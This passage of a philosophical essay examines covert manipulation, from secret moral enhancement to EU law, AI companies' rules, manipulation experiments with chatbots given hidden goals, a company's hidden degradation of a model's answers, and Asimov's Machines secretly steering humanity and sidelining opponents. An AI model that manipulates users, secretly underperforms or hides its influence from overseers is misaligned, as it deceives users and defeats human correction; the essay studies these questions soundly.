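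In *Moral Blindness*, Harris gives more persuasive examples of losses that people never notice. Suppose that officials secretly cancel a man's passport, but he never tries to travel. Or suppose that the machine erases Harris's knowledge of Italian while he sleeps, and he dies without ever having occasion to speak it. Harris thinks he would clearly have suffered an injury. If he is right, people can be wronged without knowing it, much as Ripstein's homeowner had a complaint about a nap she never discovered.

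But Harris was entitled to his Italian, and the traveller was presumably entitled to his passport, whereas nobody is entitled to murder. Persson and Savulescu reply that a right to autonomy doesn't include a right to commit atrocities, and this seems correct. The examples show that removing an option can wrong someone who never misses it, but not that removing the option of murder does.

People who would never murder anyone may still have a complaint, because the machine would read their minds. Persson and Savulescu compare the machine with God, whom believers don't accuse of violating their privacy, and suggest that there may be no right to privacy. Many people will find it easier to believe that a computer built by other people is different from God than that they have no right to privacy.

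In *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment*, Garry Young (2020) also points out that people who know about the machine can no longer confidently give anyone, even themselves, credit for not doing terrible things. In the ordinary world, people usually deserve that credit because they know they could have done them. Suppose a man picks up a knife in a quarrel with his brother and then puts it down. Frankfurt's argument may show that he deserves praise if his conscience stopped him, but he can't tell whether it was his conscience or the machine.

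A machine that told people when it had stopped them would largely avoid this problem. The man's brother would be just as safe, since the machine could intervene again if necessary, and innocent people would know that their decisions were their own. Protecting victims requires preventing the crime, but it gives no obvious reason to hide the intervention from the person who was stopped.

Harris also asked who would regulate the machine. Persson and Savulescu suggest regular review by an elected assembly. But their plan would permanently forbid some acts and permanently allow others, and the machine would stop assembly members who were about to decide otherwise. It would then alter votes as well as prevent violence, and the people who wrote the permanent rules would have power that no later majority could take away. Sparrow objects that such a machine would subject people to domination even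 if it never intervened.

### Protecting others and benefiting the person altered

The arguments for Crutchfield's proposal and for the God Machine appeal to benefits both for other people and for those being manipulated. Stopping a would-be murderer protects his victim, and may also spare him prison and the burden of having killed someone. Making everyone kinder might protect humanity from catastrophe, and might also give kinder people better lives. Crutchfield describes moral enhancement as a health intervention, which suggests concern for the people who receive it. But he answers the charge of paternalism by appealing to the far greater importance of preventing ultimate harm.

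Protecting others can justify much that a person's own good cannot. Savulescu and Persson defend the God Machine with Mill's harm principle, which gives some support to a machine that stops murderers but none to one that secretly improves people for their own sake.

A would-be murderer has little ground for complaint when somebody stops him, and few people think that even lying to him about where his victim is hiding wrongs him. But Crutchfield's programme would alter everyone, including people who would never hurt anybody, because the organisers can't tell who is dangerous. The harmless people would be contributing to public safety, like healthy people in quarantine. Under one of the frameworks Crutchfield uses, officials must do something in return for people who comply with such measures, but it is difficult to repay people properly for a sacrifice without telling them they have made it.

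Now suppose that a bad-tempered woman lives alone and harms no one. Secretly giving her a drug would make her patient and sympathetic. Suppose also that she would enjoy life more and never find out. The objections based on side effects, abuse and discovery then no longer apply, nor does the worry that somebody might have used the drug to make her docile.

Most of the case for secrecy also no longer applies. Crutchfield wanted to prevent people from refusing because those who refused might destroy the world. If this woman refuses, she stays bad-tempered, but nobody is in danger. There is no obvious reason to fine or imprison her either, so we can't defend the secret programme by saying it spares her punishment.

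The objections about self-government are stronger here. Harris's defence of the freedom to do wrong was weak when the wrong was murder, but it is much more convincing when the choice mainly affects the person making it. He describes seriously ill people who hoard painkillers so they can end their lives if they choose. The machine secretly replaces the tablets with sugar pills. Even if they all die naturally without trying to take the tablets, they have lost control over something that many people think was theirs to decide. The bad-tempered woman's character is at least as much her own business. If people have the right Parry describes, to decide how others may use their good, it would also apply here, since the helpers' only excuse is her good.

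Sparrow's comparison with education also holds. Someone who tries to teach the woman patience must be ready to give her reasons, and may discover from her answers that he was wrong. Someone who drugs her treats her as an object to adjust, even if both methods would leave her brain in the same state. Sparrow may exaggerate how much teaching depends on reasons, since parents also train small children by habit and example, but the comparison still applies to the woman because she is an adult who could have answered if given reasons.

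Moral improvement also may not benefit the person improved. Persson and Savulescu want to increase sympathy because people's self-regarding desires often stop them from helping the poor. Someone who gives away more of her money becomes a better person but may not have a better life. The stipulation that the bad-tempered woman will be happier therefore holds for only some of the changes moral enhancers want to make.

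Her complaint would be weaker if the drug removed something she already wanted to lose. Thomas Douglas argues in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* that reducing emotional bias, or the temptation to act against one's sincere judgment, need not restrict the freedom to be immoral. If the woman hates her temper and has tried for years to control it, the drug would serve her own aim, much as Amy's friends served Amy's. But then the helpers could offer her the drug, and she would probably accept.

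Crutchfield might reply that the drug would work only if its recipient didn't know she had taken it. But she could still agree in advance to receive it at some point in the next few years without learning when, just as people who join blinded drug trials consent to receive either a drug or a placebo without knowing which.

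## Rules on hidden influence by AI systems

Chatbots already advise people about their money, health and relationships, and lawmakers and AI companies have written rules about how these systems may influence users. The European Union bans manipulation by AI only when it does significant harm or is likely to. Anthropic and OpenAI tell their chatbots not to manipulate people, mostly regardless of whether it would do harm. The EU's ban would probably not cover a chatbot that secretly manipulated someone into giving up smoking, but Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, is not supposed to do this.

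### The ban in the EU's AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act covers companies that supply AI systems and organisations that use them in their work. They break it only if the system uses a manipulative technique, the technique materially distorts somebody's behaviour, and the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explain these conditions but do not bind the courts.

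The technique can be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. Subliminal techniques include images that flash too quickly for anyone to notice. Manipulative techniques typically exploit biases or psychological weaknesses, and deceptive ones present false or misleading information. Most of these techniques are covert, but the ban also covers influence that people notice but cannot resist. The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. A chatbot might learn to manipulate from its training data, or because people rated manipulative answers higher during training.

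A technique distorts people's behaviour if it appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision and so leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. In the Commission's view, making an informed decision includes understanding how the system might be affecting one's behaviour. People under hidden influence will rarely meet this demanding standard.

The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and it can fall on someone other than the user. Authorities should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and temporary discomfort do not normally count.

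Suppose a chatbot had told the sister, as her brother did, that someone at the firm was asking whether she would apply. The chatbot would have used a deceptive technique and led her to a decision she would not otherwise have made. But the ban would not apply, because she got a job she loves.

The user's benefit matters here, not the company's good intentions. The Commission gives the example of a company that offers a chatbot to help people live healthily. If the chatbot exploits users' weaknesses and gets some of them to exercise without rest or water, and heart attacks are foreseeable, the company breaks the law even though it wanted to help.

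According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Commission first proposed to ban only subliminal techniques. The European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive ones, and extended the ban to systems that distort behaviour unintentionally. The requirement of harm remained, and it seems to have remained after later changes too. *EU AI Act Prohibited Practices*, a guide to the law that was online in September 2026, describes an additional ban on AI-generated child abuse material but gives the same conditions for manipulation as before.

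### The chatbot that helps smokers to quit

One of the Commission's examples of beneficial manipulation is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people towards healthier lives and away from habits such as smoking. The Commission considers any discomfort from quitting "outweighed by the long-term benefits for users' health", so it puts the chatbot outside the ban. It adds that the chatbot makes no hidden attempt to influence people beyond promoting healthy habits. This reassurance is odd, because promoting healthy habits by subliminal means is itself a hidden attempt to influence people.

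Another of its examples is an app that teaches languages by subliminal techniques. The Commission says this app is not manipulative if the company is open about how it works and users freely agree to it. Similarly, therapists may use subliminal techniques to treat mental illness if the patient, or a legal representative, has given explicit consent. The Commission mentions no such agreement in the smoking example, so unlike the language learners, the smokers may have chosen neither the method nor the goal. If manipulation can wrong people it benefits, only the smokers have grounds for complaint, but the ban treats the two apps alike.

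The legal commentary *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (Privacy World, 2025) suggests that one could read the guidelines as permitting manipulation that people are not conscious of when it is for the user's benefit. Its argument is partly mistaken, because it assumes that the ban applies only if a company intends to cause significant harm, and the Commission says that such intent is not required. Its conclusion is still right about Article 5(1)(a), as the smoking example shows.

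The Commission justifies the ban by appealing to human dignity and autonomy, although the ban may at first seem to imply that only harm and the risk of harm count against hidden influence. It says the ban is meant to prevent AI systems from reducing people to "mere tools for achieving certain ends". This is close to Kant's formula, which makes no exception for using people as tools in ways that improve their health.

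This is probably because lawmakers have reasons not to punish every wrong. Companies that break Article 5 face the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high. One can think that the brother wronged his sister, or that the company that makes the smoking chatbot wronged its users, without wanting to fine either of them.

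Other EU laws have lower thresholds. The Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, and the consumer law on unfair commercial practices does not require significant harm. The smoking chatbot could therefore fall outside Article 5(1)(a) and still be illegal, depending on who offers it and how.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

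Anthropic trains Claude to act on the values in a document it calls a constitution. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypassing their rational agency. It may appeal to people's emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Claude could therefore remind Amy how frightened she used to be, but not invent an affair. It should not tell white lies either, which rules out the brother's kind of encouragement.

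Anthropic also tells Claude that if it would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. This check resembles Dowding and Oprea's hypothetical disclosure test, and a model that was sure it knew best could pass it as easily as the employer who is passionate about thrift.

These rules apply whether or not the influence harms the user. One passage is less strict. Businesses that build products on Claude can change much of its behaviour, but Anthropic lists some protections for users that they cannot remove, including that Claude will not manipulate users against their interests. This wording gives a business only a weak argument for having Claude manipulate users for their own good, because the same item also requires Claude to follow the general rules on honesty and manipulation.

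Anthropic's reasons are partly about consequences. It points out that Claude talks to so many people that a lie which seems kind in one conversation could damage trust in everything else Claude says. Someone who holds the risk view could accept this completely. We can't tell what people think is wrong with manipulation just from the kind of rule they write, since the EU appeals to dignity to defend a ban that depends on harm, and Anthropic appeals partly to good effects to defend a rule that mostly ignores harm.

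OpenAI's corresponding document is the Model Spec. In the versions published in 2025, OpenAI tells its models never to steer users in pursuit of the models' own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation, by concealing relevant facts or by emphasising some views and omitting others. This rule may not cover a model that secretly steers a smoker towards quitting, since the model might seem to be serving the smoker's agenda. But OpenAI also tells its models not to mislead users by withholding information that would materially change their understanding. This honesty rule covers much of what the first rule may miss, including selective truth-telling like that of Breakey's Anna. Users can waive the honesty rule for themselves, but businesses cannot waive it for them.

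Both documents are instructions to a model, which may not always follow them, and the company can rewrite them. They give users no legal claim, but they can cover small wrongs that nobody would want to take to court, as a friend's rule against white lies does.

### Sunstein's and Douglas's proposed rights

Cass Sunstein argues that people have a moral right not to be manipulated, whether by governments or companies. He is more cautious about the law, because manipulation is hard to define and a general ban could be vague and too broad. He would start by prohibiting particular practices, because he considers some manipulators thieves. For example, a company that hides a fee until the last page takes people's money without their real consent, even if everything on the page is true.

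Manipulation that benefits someone can still violate their moral right not to be manipulated. In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Sunstein allows that someone might rightly manipulate his wife to reduce a serious risk to her health, but says this could still be a pro tanto wrong. He also recalls that when doctors found that his father had a brain tumour and about a year to live, his mother told his father that they had found nothing serious. On whether she was wrong to lie, Sunstein writes, "I don't know." If benefit were a sufficient defence, he would only need to ask whether the lie made his father's remaining year happier.

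Whether the manipulation benefits the person would matter more under the laws Sunstein would begin with. Theft requires a loss, and the chatbot in the smoking example takes nobody's money. If taking a decision from the smoker also counted as theft, every manipulator would be a thief, and the comparison would no longer help lawmakers choose which practices to ban first. Sunstein's legal proposal would probably leave the smoker unprotected, as Article 5(1)(a) does.

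In 2026 Thomas Douglas, who devised the vegetable spray example, defended a right against mental interference. We can understand this right by comparing it with the right against bodily interference. A surgeon who removes a competent patient's appendix without her consent infringes her right even if the operation saves her life. If people have a similar right over their minds, a company that secretly alters a smoker's desires infringes it even if he lives ten years longer. The benefit might sometimes outweigh the right, but he could still have a complaint.

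This comparison, like the one with Ripstein's house, is harder to apply to ordinary influence. A right against mental interference has to distinguish interference from the other ways people affect one another's minds, and the definitions of manipulation disagreed about how to do that. Subliminal images are a fairly clear case of interference because they give people nothing to think about. It is much less clear whether a chatbot interferes with a smoker's mind by telling them only true and frightening things about lung cancer.

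### How researchers define manipulation by AI

People who test AI systems for manipulation also have to define it. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, define manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens people's capacity to reason. They say they will use "manipulation" and "harmful manipulation" interchangeably.

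This does not rule out beneficial manipulation by definition, because they distinguish two sorts of harm. Manipulation always involves process harm, because it fails to respect the way people deliberate. It also causes outcome harm if it changes what people believe or do and the change is bad for them. On this view, the smoking chatbot does process harm without outcome harm. They note that the AI Act mainly addresses outcomes. Process harm is closer to a wrong, like the harm that Susser and colleagues see in well-meant manipulation.

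They measured the two separately in nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, America and India. Participants either discussed public policy, money or health with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards a particular view, or read cards that favoured one side. In some conversations the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, and in others they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. The model could change what people believed and did, but the number of manipulative tactics it used did not consistently predict whether it succeeded.

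If this is true more generally, regulators who look only for harm will miss many failed attempts at manipulation. The companies' rules cover these attempts, but a company that counts manipulative tactics will learn little about how much its model changes people's minds. The studies can't show whether participants gained or lost, though. The researchers used changes in belief and behaviour as a stand-in for harm, partly because deliberately harming participants would be unethical.

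*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) separates the definition of manipulation from the moral judgment about it. The first step in its taxonomy, PUPPET, is to decide whether an influence is manipulation, based on how hidden it is, whether it exploits people's weaknesses, and how closely the system tailors it to the individual. The second step is to judge whether the manipulation is wrong, which depends on whether the user benefits, and also on how vulnerable she is, how easily she could reverse what she does, and how much more power the other side has.

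For example, a lonely person might tell a chatbot that he has nobody to talk to. A chatbot with a hidden commercial aim might encourage him to rely on it, while one with a hidden benevolent aim might help him find company. Shen and colleagues tested both kinds of hidden aim with 1,035 people. They recognise that what is good for society can be paternalistic towards the individual, as when a model steers someone away from a choice she has carefully considered.

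This approach is better for asking whether benefit excuses manipulation, because it does not settle the answer in advance. But if researchers simply sort hidden aims into harmful and prosocial ones, they may forget that the prosocial aims are hidden too. Akbulut and colleagues cannot make this mistake, since their definition implies that all manipulation harms people in one way. They have to assume, though, that every case of manipulation has something wrong with it, which Cohen denies.

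### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic apologised to its users for influencing their work without telling them. On 9 June it had released a new model, Claude Fable 5, with restrictions on uses it considered dangerous. If someone asked for certain kinds of help with biology or cybersecurity, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. If someone asked for help developing the most advanced AI models, Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful, for example by altering the request before the model received it. Anthropic had written that these limits would "not be visible to the user", as Willison (2026) pointed out in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

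Anthropic had disclosed this policy in the model's system card, a 319-page safety report, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Like the White House drug office, the company had announced its general policy without telling people when it was applying it. An engineer who had read the card would still not know whether a poor answer was the best Fable could do.

Criticism began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage", and that some researchers who usually sympathise with Anthropic also objected. Anthropic said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026), dated 11 June, keeps the restriction, and Anthropic still worries about speeding up other developers who may not have comparable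 safeguards. But Opus now answers the restricted requests, and users of Anthropic's apps see when this happens.

The hidden limits also did something Claude should not do under Anthropic's constitution. Claude may decline to help without giving its reasons, but it should not deliberately give a weaker answer while pretending otherwise. Anthropic could reply that this rule covers Claude's own choices, not limits the company imposed from outside. That would hardly satisfy a user, because the answer is equally misleading in both cases.

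The episode is useful because Anthropic ended the secrecy but kept the restriction. Openness even made things worse for users in one respect. According to The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026), Anthropic said that people can probe visible safeguards and find ways round them, so it would have to block more harmless requests for a while to keep the safeguards robust. Users who cared only about how much help they got had little reason to welcome the change.

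Several critics welcomed the change. Willison (2026) called it good news in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction as well. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thought that Anthropic had legitimate reasons for the restriction but made a serious mistake by hiding it. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible filters, though he found them frustrating, but objected strongly to the silent one. He later praised the quick change but said that it did not fully repair the broken trust.

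These reactions suggest that people object to hidden limits partly because they are hidden. But a defender of the risk view can reply that users might have welcomed the notice simply because secrecy made the restriction more harmful. An engineer who doesn't know that Fable is holding back may spend weeks building on bad advice instead of asking a different model. Hidden limits also spoil evaluations, since someone who tests Fable on AI research can't tell whether a low score reflects the model's ability or Anthropic's interference.

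Concerns about competition added to the anger. Ball thought the policy would strengthen the suspicion that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard, who runs a non-profit AI research group, complained that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own research while sabotaging other people's. Being open about the restriction does not resolve this complaint, and some critics objected to more than the secrecy, since Willison wanted the restriction itself removed.

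Anthropic was also trying to protect the public from AI systems that others might build carelessly, rather than to benefit the users it misled. It therefore could not tell an engineer that her weakened answer was for her own good. Its position was more like that of the organisers of Crutchfield's programme than that of Amy's friends.

A closer comparison would be a model that secretly gave poor help to students who asked it to write their essays, because they would learn more by writing them themselves. Suppose this worked, and years later the students were glad of the skill. A student who found out could still complain, like the engineer, that she had thought the model was doing its best. The company could answer that she had benefited, and Article 5(1)(a) would probably not apply, since she had suffered no significant harm. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude could decline to write the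 essay, but it would have to tell her it was declining.

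## Machines that secretly steer the whole world for its good

In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), machines mislead everybody on Earth, whereas an AI company that hides what its chatbot is doing misleads the people who use it. Four computers, known as the Machines, each run the economy of one region of the world, and there are no more wars. But small things have started to go wrong. World Steel has made too much steel, a canal in Mexico is two months late and a Spanish mercury mine is producing less than it should.

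Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, finds that people involved in these failures belong to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. He assumes they are ignoring the Machines' instructions in order to discredit the Machines, and he plans to outlaw the Society. Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, tells him that nobody can upset the economy that way, because the Machines expect some people to disobey and allow for it in their calculations. She believes the Machines are causing the failures deliberately, to ease their opponents out of important jobs before those opponents can turn the public against them.

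Asimov's robots may not harm human beings. Calvin thinks the Machines apply this rule to humanity as a whole, and count their own destruction among the worst harms humanity could suffer. They hurt their opponents as little as they can. Vrasayana, a manufacturer, loses his factory because a more efficient one opens in the same city and the Machine never warned him to modernise. He takes a lesser job in the new plant. Francisco Villafranca, the engineer in charge of the canal, is blamed for a cave-in. He says that he followed the Machine's figures and that it has since changed its answer. Nobody believes him, and he resigns.

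When Byerley asks a Machine what is going wrong, it replies that the matter "admits of no explanation". Calvin thinks it is keeping quiet because the truth might make people unhappy and hurt their pride.

If she is right, Villafranca has an obvious complaint. The Machines deceived him, got him removed from his post and left his colleagues thinking he had blamed a computer for his own mistake. But most people, unlike him, enjoy peace and a well-run economy and could not name anything they have lost.

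Perhaps each person in Asimov's world has only the small complaint an employee has when her company doesn't explain its pension default. That would make more than three billion small complaints. But adding them up doesn't give anybody a large one, and each person's benefit could outweigh that person's complaint. If steering a whole world is worse than steering the same people one at a time, the reason must be something that happens only when hidden influence reaches nearly everyone.

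### Approval that the steerer produced

One such effect is that the steerer may come to decide what people value, and so whether they approve of having been steered. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this prospect in *On the Abolition of Man* (2024), an essay on C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*. Lewis imagined a generation that learns to shape human nature as it pleases. A few hundred "conditioners" then choose the values of everyone who comes after them, including whether those people will have a conscience and what kind.

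If asked whether they were glad of what the conditioners had done, those later people would give the answer the conditioners had prepared them to give. The psychiatric patient who thanks his family for secretly medicating him presents the same problem on a small scale. But his relatives haven't taken the drug, and they can compare his thanks with what he said before he fell ill. After several generations of worldwide steering, nobody unaffected would be left to make that comparison. Old books would survive, but people would judge them by the values the steerer had given them.

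A passage in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* describes how this might feel. The narrator explores a beautiful world that an AI has designed. Every doubt he has about it soon turns into further proof that the AI understands what he values. Meanwhile, the AI is hiding terrible suffering in parts of the world too complex for him to grasp. If there were no such suffering, as in the idealised case, his experience would be just the same, so he can't tell from his own approval which world he is in.

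This removes some evidence, but it doesn't yet show that anyone has been wronged. Parents also shape the values by which their children later judge them. Carlsmith points out that they can't just ask a small child what sort of person she wants to become, because she has no settled values yet. They have to form some of those values themselves.

Carlsmith also thinks Lewis confuses changing people with creating different people. Suppose Alice cares only about making paperclips. If someone breaks into her house and alters her brain so that she cares about joy instead, they have treated her tyrannically. But if someone could create either Alice or Bob, who loves joy, and chooses Bob, they haven't overridden anybody's values. Bob is glad to exist, and on Carlsmith's view he is as free as anyone else, even if his creator knew exactly what he would choose.

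Steering that lasted for centuries would mostly affect people like Bob, since it would influence who met whom and therefore who was born. Unlike the people alive when the steering began, who are in Alice's position, they couldn't complain that the steerer had replaced values they once held. They might still have a complaint about what happens after they are born. Bob's creator leaves him to make his own choices, whereas the Machines would keep managing these people's circumstances all their lives, perhaps until the small adjustments amounted to global manipulation.

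Bob's gladness doesn't excuse everything about how he came to exist. Carlsmith mentions a dictator who fills the future with happy, loyal copies of himself. This would still look like tyranny, even though each copy would approve of it.

### Living under a kind master

Even if the Machines left everyone's values alone, people would still depend on their goodwill. According to the political philosopher Philip Pettit's theory, that dependence alone makes people unfree. He says that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in certain of the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the powerful party to follow the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them.

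Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to a well-meaning superintelligent AI. He argues that the pets of kind owners are still pets, because they run and play only while their owners allow it. Similarly, an AI that could hurt people if it wanted to dominates them, even if it will never want to. Sparrow thinks human freedom would require an AI that could not act against people's interests, presumably because its design stopped it from ever wanting to. He doubts that anybody could build one.

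Asimov's Machines cannot want to harm humanity, but they do not meet this requirement because they rely on their own judgment of what harms it. Calvin says that the best future for people might be farming villages, a rigid caste system, or anarchy, and that the Machines would take everyone there without asking. On Pettit's definition, they dominate people, however reliably they do good.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, objects that Sparrow's argument would also apply to a perfectly good God, who could interfere in anyone's life and whom nobody could remove. Anyone who accepts it should then hope that God does not exist. Luck expects many people to find this hard to accept, and to conclude that being dominated by something good enough might not be so bad. Sparrow could accept the conclusion about God. But the comparison suggests that people mind domination partly because real masters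 are seldom good, and someone who holds the risk view could give the same reason.

Domination also doesn't depend on secrecy, since a machine with unlimited power would dominate people just as much if it announced its every decision. But secrecy makes a difference where people could still resist, because they can't contest interference they don't know about. Pettit thinks power is compatible with freedom when the people subject to it can effectively contest its decisions. People in Asimov's story could probably still resist, since the Machines take the trouble to remove opponents who might turn the public against them.

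Secrecy also stops people from noticing their position. Pettit proposes an "eyeball test" for freedom, which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow explains that the test assumes people usually have an accurate sense of how they stand with others. Lincoln Ngoma, who governs the Tropic Region in Asimov's story, is relaxed and confident and would pass easily. He calls his Machine a labour-saving device that his people could do without if they had to, but if Calvin is right, he is wrong about who is in charge.

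### People's share in their own history

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, describes another loss in *Free to Optimize* (2009). In his example, an AI ensures that a woman has at least a million dollars. It predicts that she will earn $999,750 by herself, so it gives her $250. She seems to have made 99.975% of the money through her own efforts. But if she were going to do nothing, the AI would have predicted that and given her the whole million, so she would have ended up with a million dollars whether she worked or not.

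Yudkowsky compares this with an AI whose policy is to give her a flat $1 million and leave her to earn whatever she can. She then ends up with $1,999,750. This AI gives her far more help, but it controls her life less, because every dollar she earns now makes her a dollar richer. He concludes that people don't want to be "optimized too hard by an outside agent", and that whether they are can depend on how a helper makes its decision as well as on what it does. He also considers an AI that lies about how much it will help so that people keep making an effort, but he rejects the idea because people want to steer their own lives, not just to believe that they do.

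The Machines behave like the AI that hands over $250. An executive who defies his instructions changes nothing, because the Machine has already adjusted them to allow for his defiance. Byerley is in the same position, even though he holds the highest office in the world. Calvin warns him that if he tries to outlaw the Society, he will be hampered at every turn, so he can't affect the outcome in the way he thinks he can.

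This could happen to a single person, but people can do some things only together, such as abolishing slavery or writing a constitution. A man whose wife secretly manages his career can still campaign for a new law, and his success depends on what he and his fellow citizens do. If a machine has already arranged which laws will pass, everyone in the campaign, including him, is like the woman earning her $999,750.

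Even if humanity can't complain of losing control of its history, because it is not a person and never had a plan for it, each campaigner can. Her complaint may seem slight, since hardly anybody has much influence on history anyway, and a voter on the losing side doesn't get what she wanted either. But that voter lost to other citizens whose votes counted as much as hers, and she can try to change their minds before the next election. If the Machines fixed the result, she took no part in deciding it.

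Some people would mind this less than others. Madame Szegeczowska, who governs Asimov's European Region, says her old continent is tired and willing to leave humanity alone for a while. She would probably object little to the Machines on her own behalf, but that doesn't entitle her to give up other people's part in deciding.

### Nobody left outside to notice mistakes

In most of the earlier cases, somebody outside the arrangement could object. A legal challenge uncovered AG's sedatives, a judge eventually stopped the hidden doses A was taking, and a journalist wrote about the drug office's credits. A steerer that influences everybody also influences the judges, journalists and others who would normally catch its mistakes. Villafranca noticed that the Machine had changed its answer, but this didn't help him because everyone he complained to trusted the Machine.

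People aren't good at detecting a hidden purpose when they are its target. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked 233 people to rate the options in several imaginary decisions, discuss them with an AI adviser and then rate them again. Some people chose products, such as a fitness tracker, and others decided how to deal with a personal difficulty, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three bad ones. One group had an adviser that tried to help them, a second had an adviser with secret instructions to promote a particular bad option, and a third had an adviser with the same secret aim and a set of psychological tactics for achieving it.

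PNAS published the final version in September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the secret instructions were a scoring system. The adviser got 100 points if the person ended up preferring the hidden option, 50 for either of the other bad options and nothing for the good one. Advisers with a hidden aim raised the odds that people would prefer a worse option roughly five- to eightfold. Adding psychological tactics made no reliable difference.

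Most people still called these advisers helpful. In product decisions, 86.8% described the adviser with only the secret instructions that way, as did 78.9% for the one that also had tactics and 97.5% for the honest adviser. In personal decisions, people called the adviser with only the secret instructions helpful almost as often as the honest one (86.5% against 87.2%).

Sabour and colleagues found that 13.2% of the people steered on products by one dishonest adviser, and 28.9% of those steered by the other, mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked. The choices were imaginary, and people might be more careful with their own money. Because the hidden aims were harmful, the experiment can't show whether people would have a complaint about hidden help. It does show that users' satisfaction is poor evidence that an adviser is serving them.

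Sabour and colleagues could discover this only because they were outside the experiment. They knew which options were bad, had an honest adviser for comparison, and told the participants the truth afterwards. If a single machine steered the whole world, there would be no unsteered group for comparison and nobody to tell people the truth afterwards.

Telling people they are being manipulated may not undo the effect. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes experiments in which more than 2,500 people used writing software that suggested biased ways to finish their sentences. Their opinions on matters such as the death penalty and fracking moved towards the bias without their realising it. Neither warning them beforehand nor explaining the bias afterwards stopped the shift. The results appeared in *Science Advances* (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions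 covertly change how users think about important topics*). Shifting opinions on a few topics is far from shaping a civilisation, but the experiments give some reason to doubt that a world that discovered it was being steered could easily recover its own judgment.

### How likely a mistake would have to be

Someone who holds the risk view can fully explain this objection, because it concerns what happens if the steerer is wrong. An illustrative calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on the chance of error.

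Suppose a machine is set to steer the world for 50 years. If it is right about what is good for people, open steering yields 10 units of benefit a year, and secret steering yields 12 because nobody resists it. If the machine is mistaken, either kind of steering does 100 units of harm a year. People who know about the steering notice the harm and stop the machine after two years, but secret steering continues for all 50.

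A machine that is right therefore produces 500 units openly or 600 in secret. One that is mistaken loses 200 units openly or 5,000 in secret. If *p* is the chance that it is mistaken, the expected results are:

- open steering: 500(1 − *p*) − 200*p* = 500 − 700*p*
- secret steering: 600(1 − *p*) − 5,000*p* = 600 − 5,600*p*

Secrecy comes out ahead only if 100 is greater than 4,900*p*, which means that the chance of a mistake must be below about 2%.

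| Chance that the machine is mistaken | Expected benefit if open | Expected benefit if secret |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 600 |
| 1% | 493 | 544 |
| 2% | 486 | 488 |
| 5% | 465 | 320 |
| 10% | 430 | 40 |

The threshold depends on the numbers chosen. For instance, if someone were sure to discover and stop the secret steering after ten years, secrecy would be the better option whenever the chance of a mistake was below about 11%. Most of the danger in the original example comes from the 48 extra years in which nobody knows about the steering.

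It would also be hard to show that the chance was as low as 2%. If the machine steered openly, outsiders could test its predictions and dispute its idea of what is good for them. When it steers secretly, the only estimate is its own, and a machine that is wrong about what is good for people may well be wrong about how reliable it is.

If there is no chance of a mistake, though, this objection no longer applies. Secrecy is then better by 100 units, and somebody who cares only about results should prefer it. Anyone who still objects has to say that secret steering wrongs people in itself, for example by dominating them or by taking away their part in deciding their future. They can treat this as a pro tanto wrong and accept that a large enough benefit would outweigh it.

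### Why it should matter that somebody is steering

When Byerley protests that mankind no longer has a say in its future, Calvin answers, "It never had any, really." People were always at the mercy of the climate, the fortunes of war and economic forces they didn't understand. None of these wronged anybody, so it can seem odd that people should be wronged when the Machines, which are kinder and better informed, take their place.

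Philosophers of free will have debated a similar question. In two cases from Alfred Mele, Chuck has deliberately trained himself to enjoy cruelty, and he kills a man. Sally has always been kind, but one night a team of psychologists erases her values and implants Chuck's. The next day she kills a neighbour. Many people think Chuck is responsible for what he did and Sally is not, though both acted on values they held at the time.

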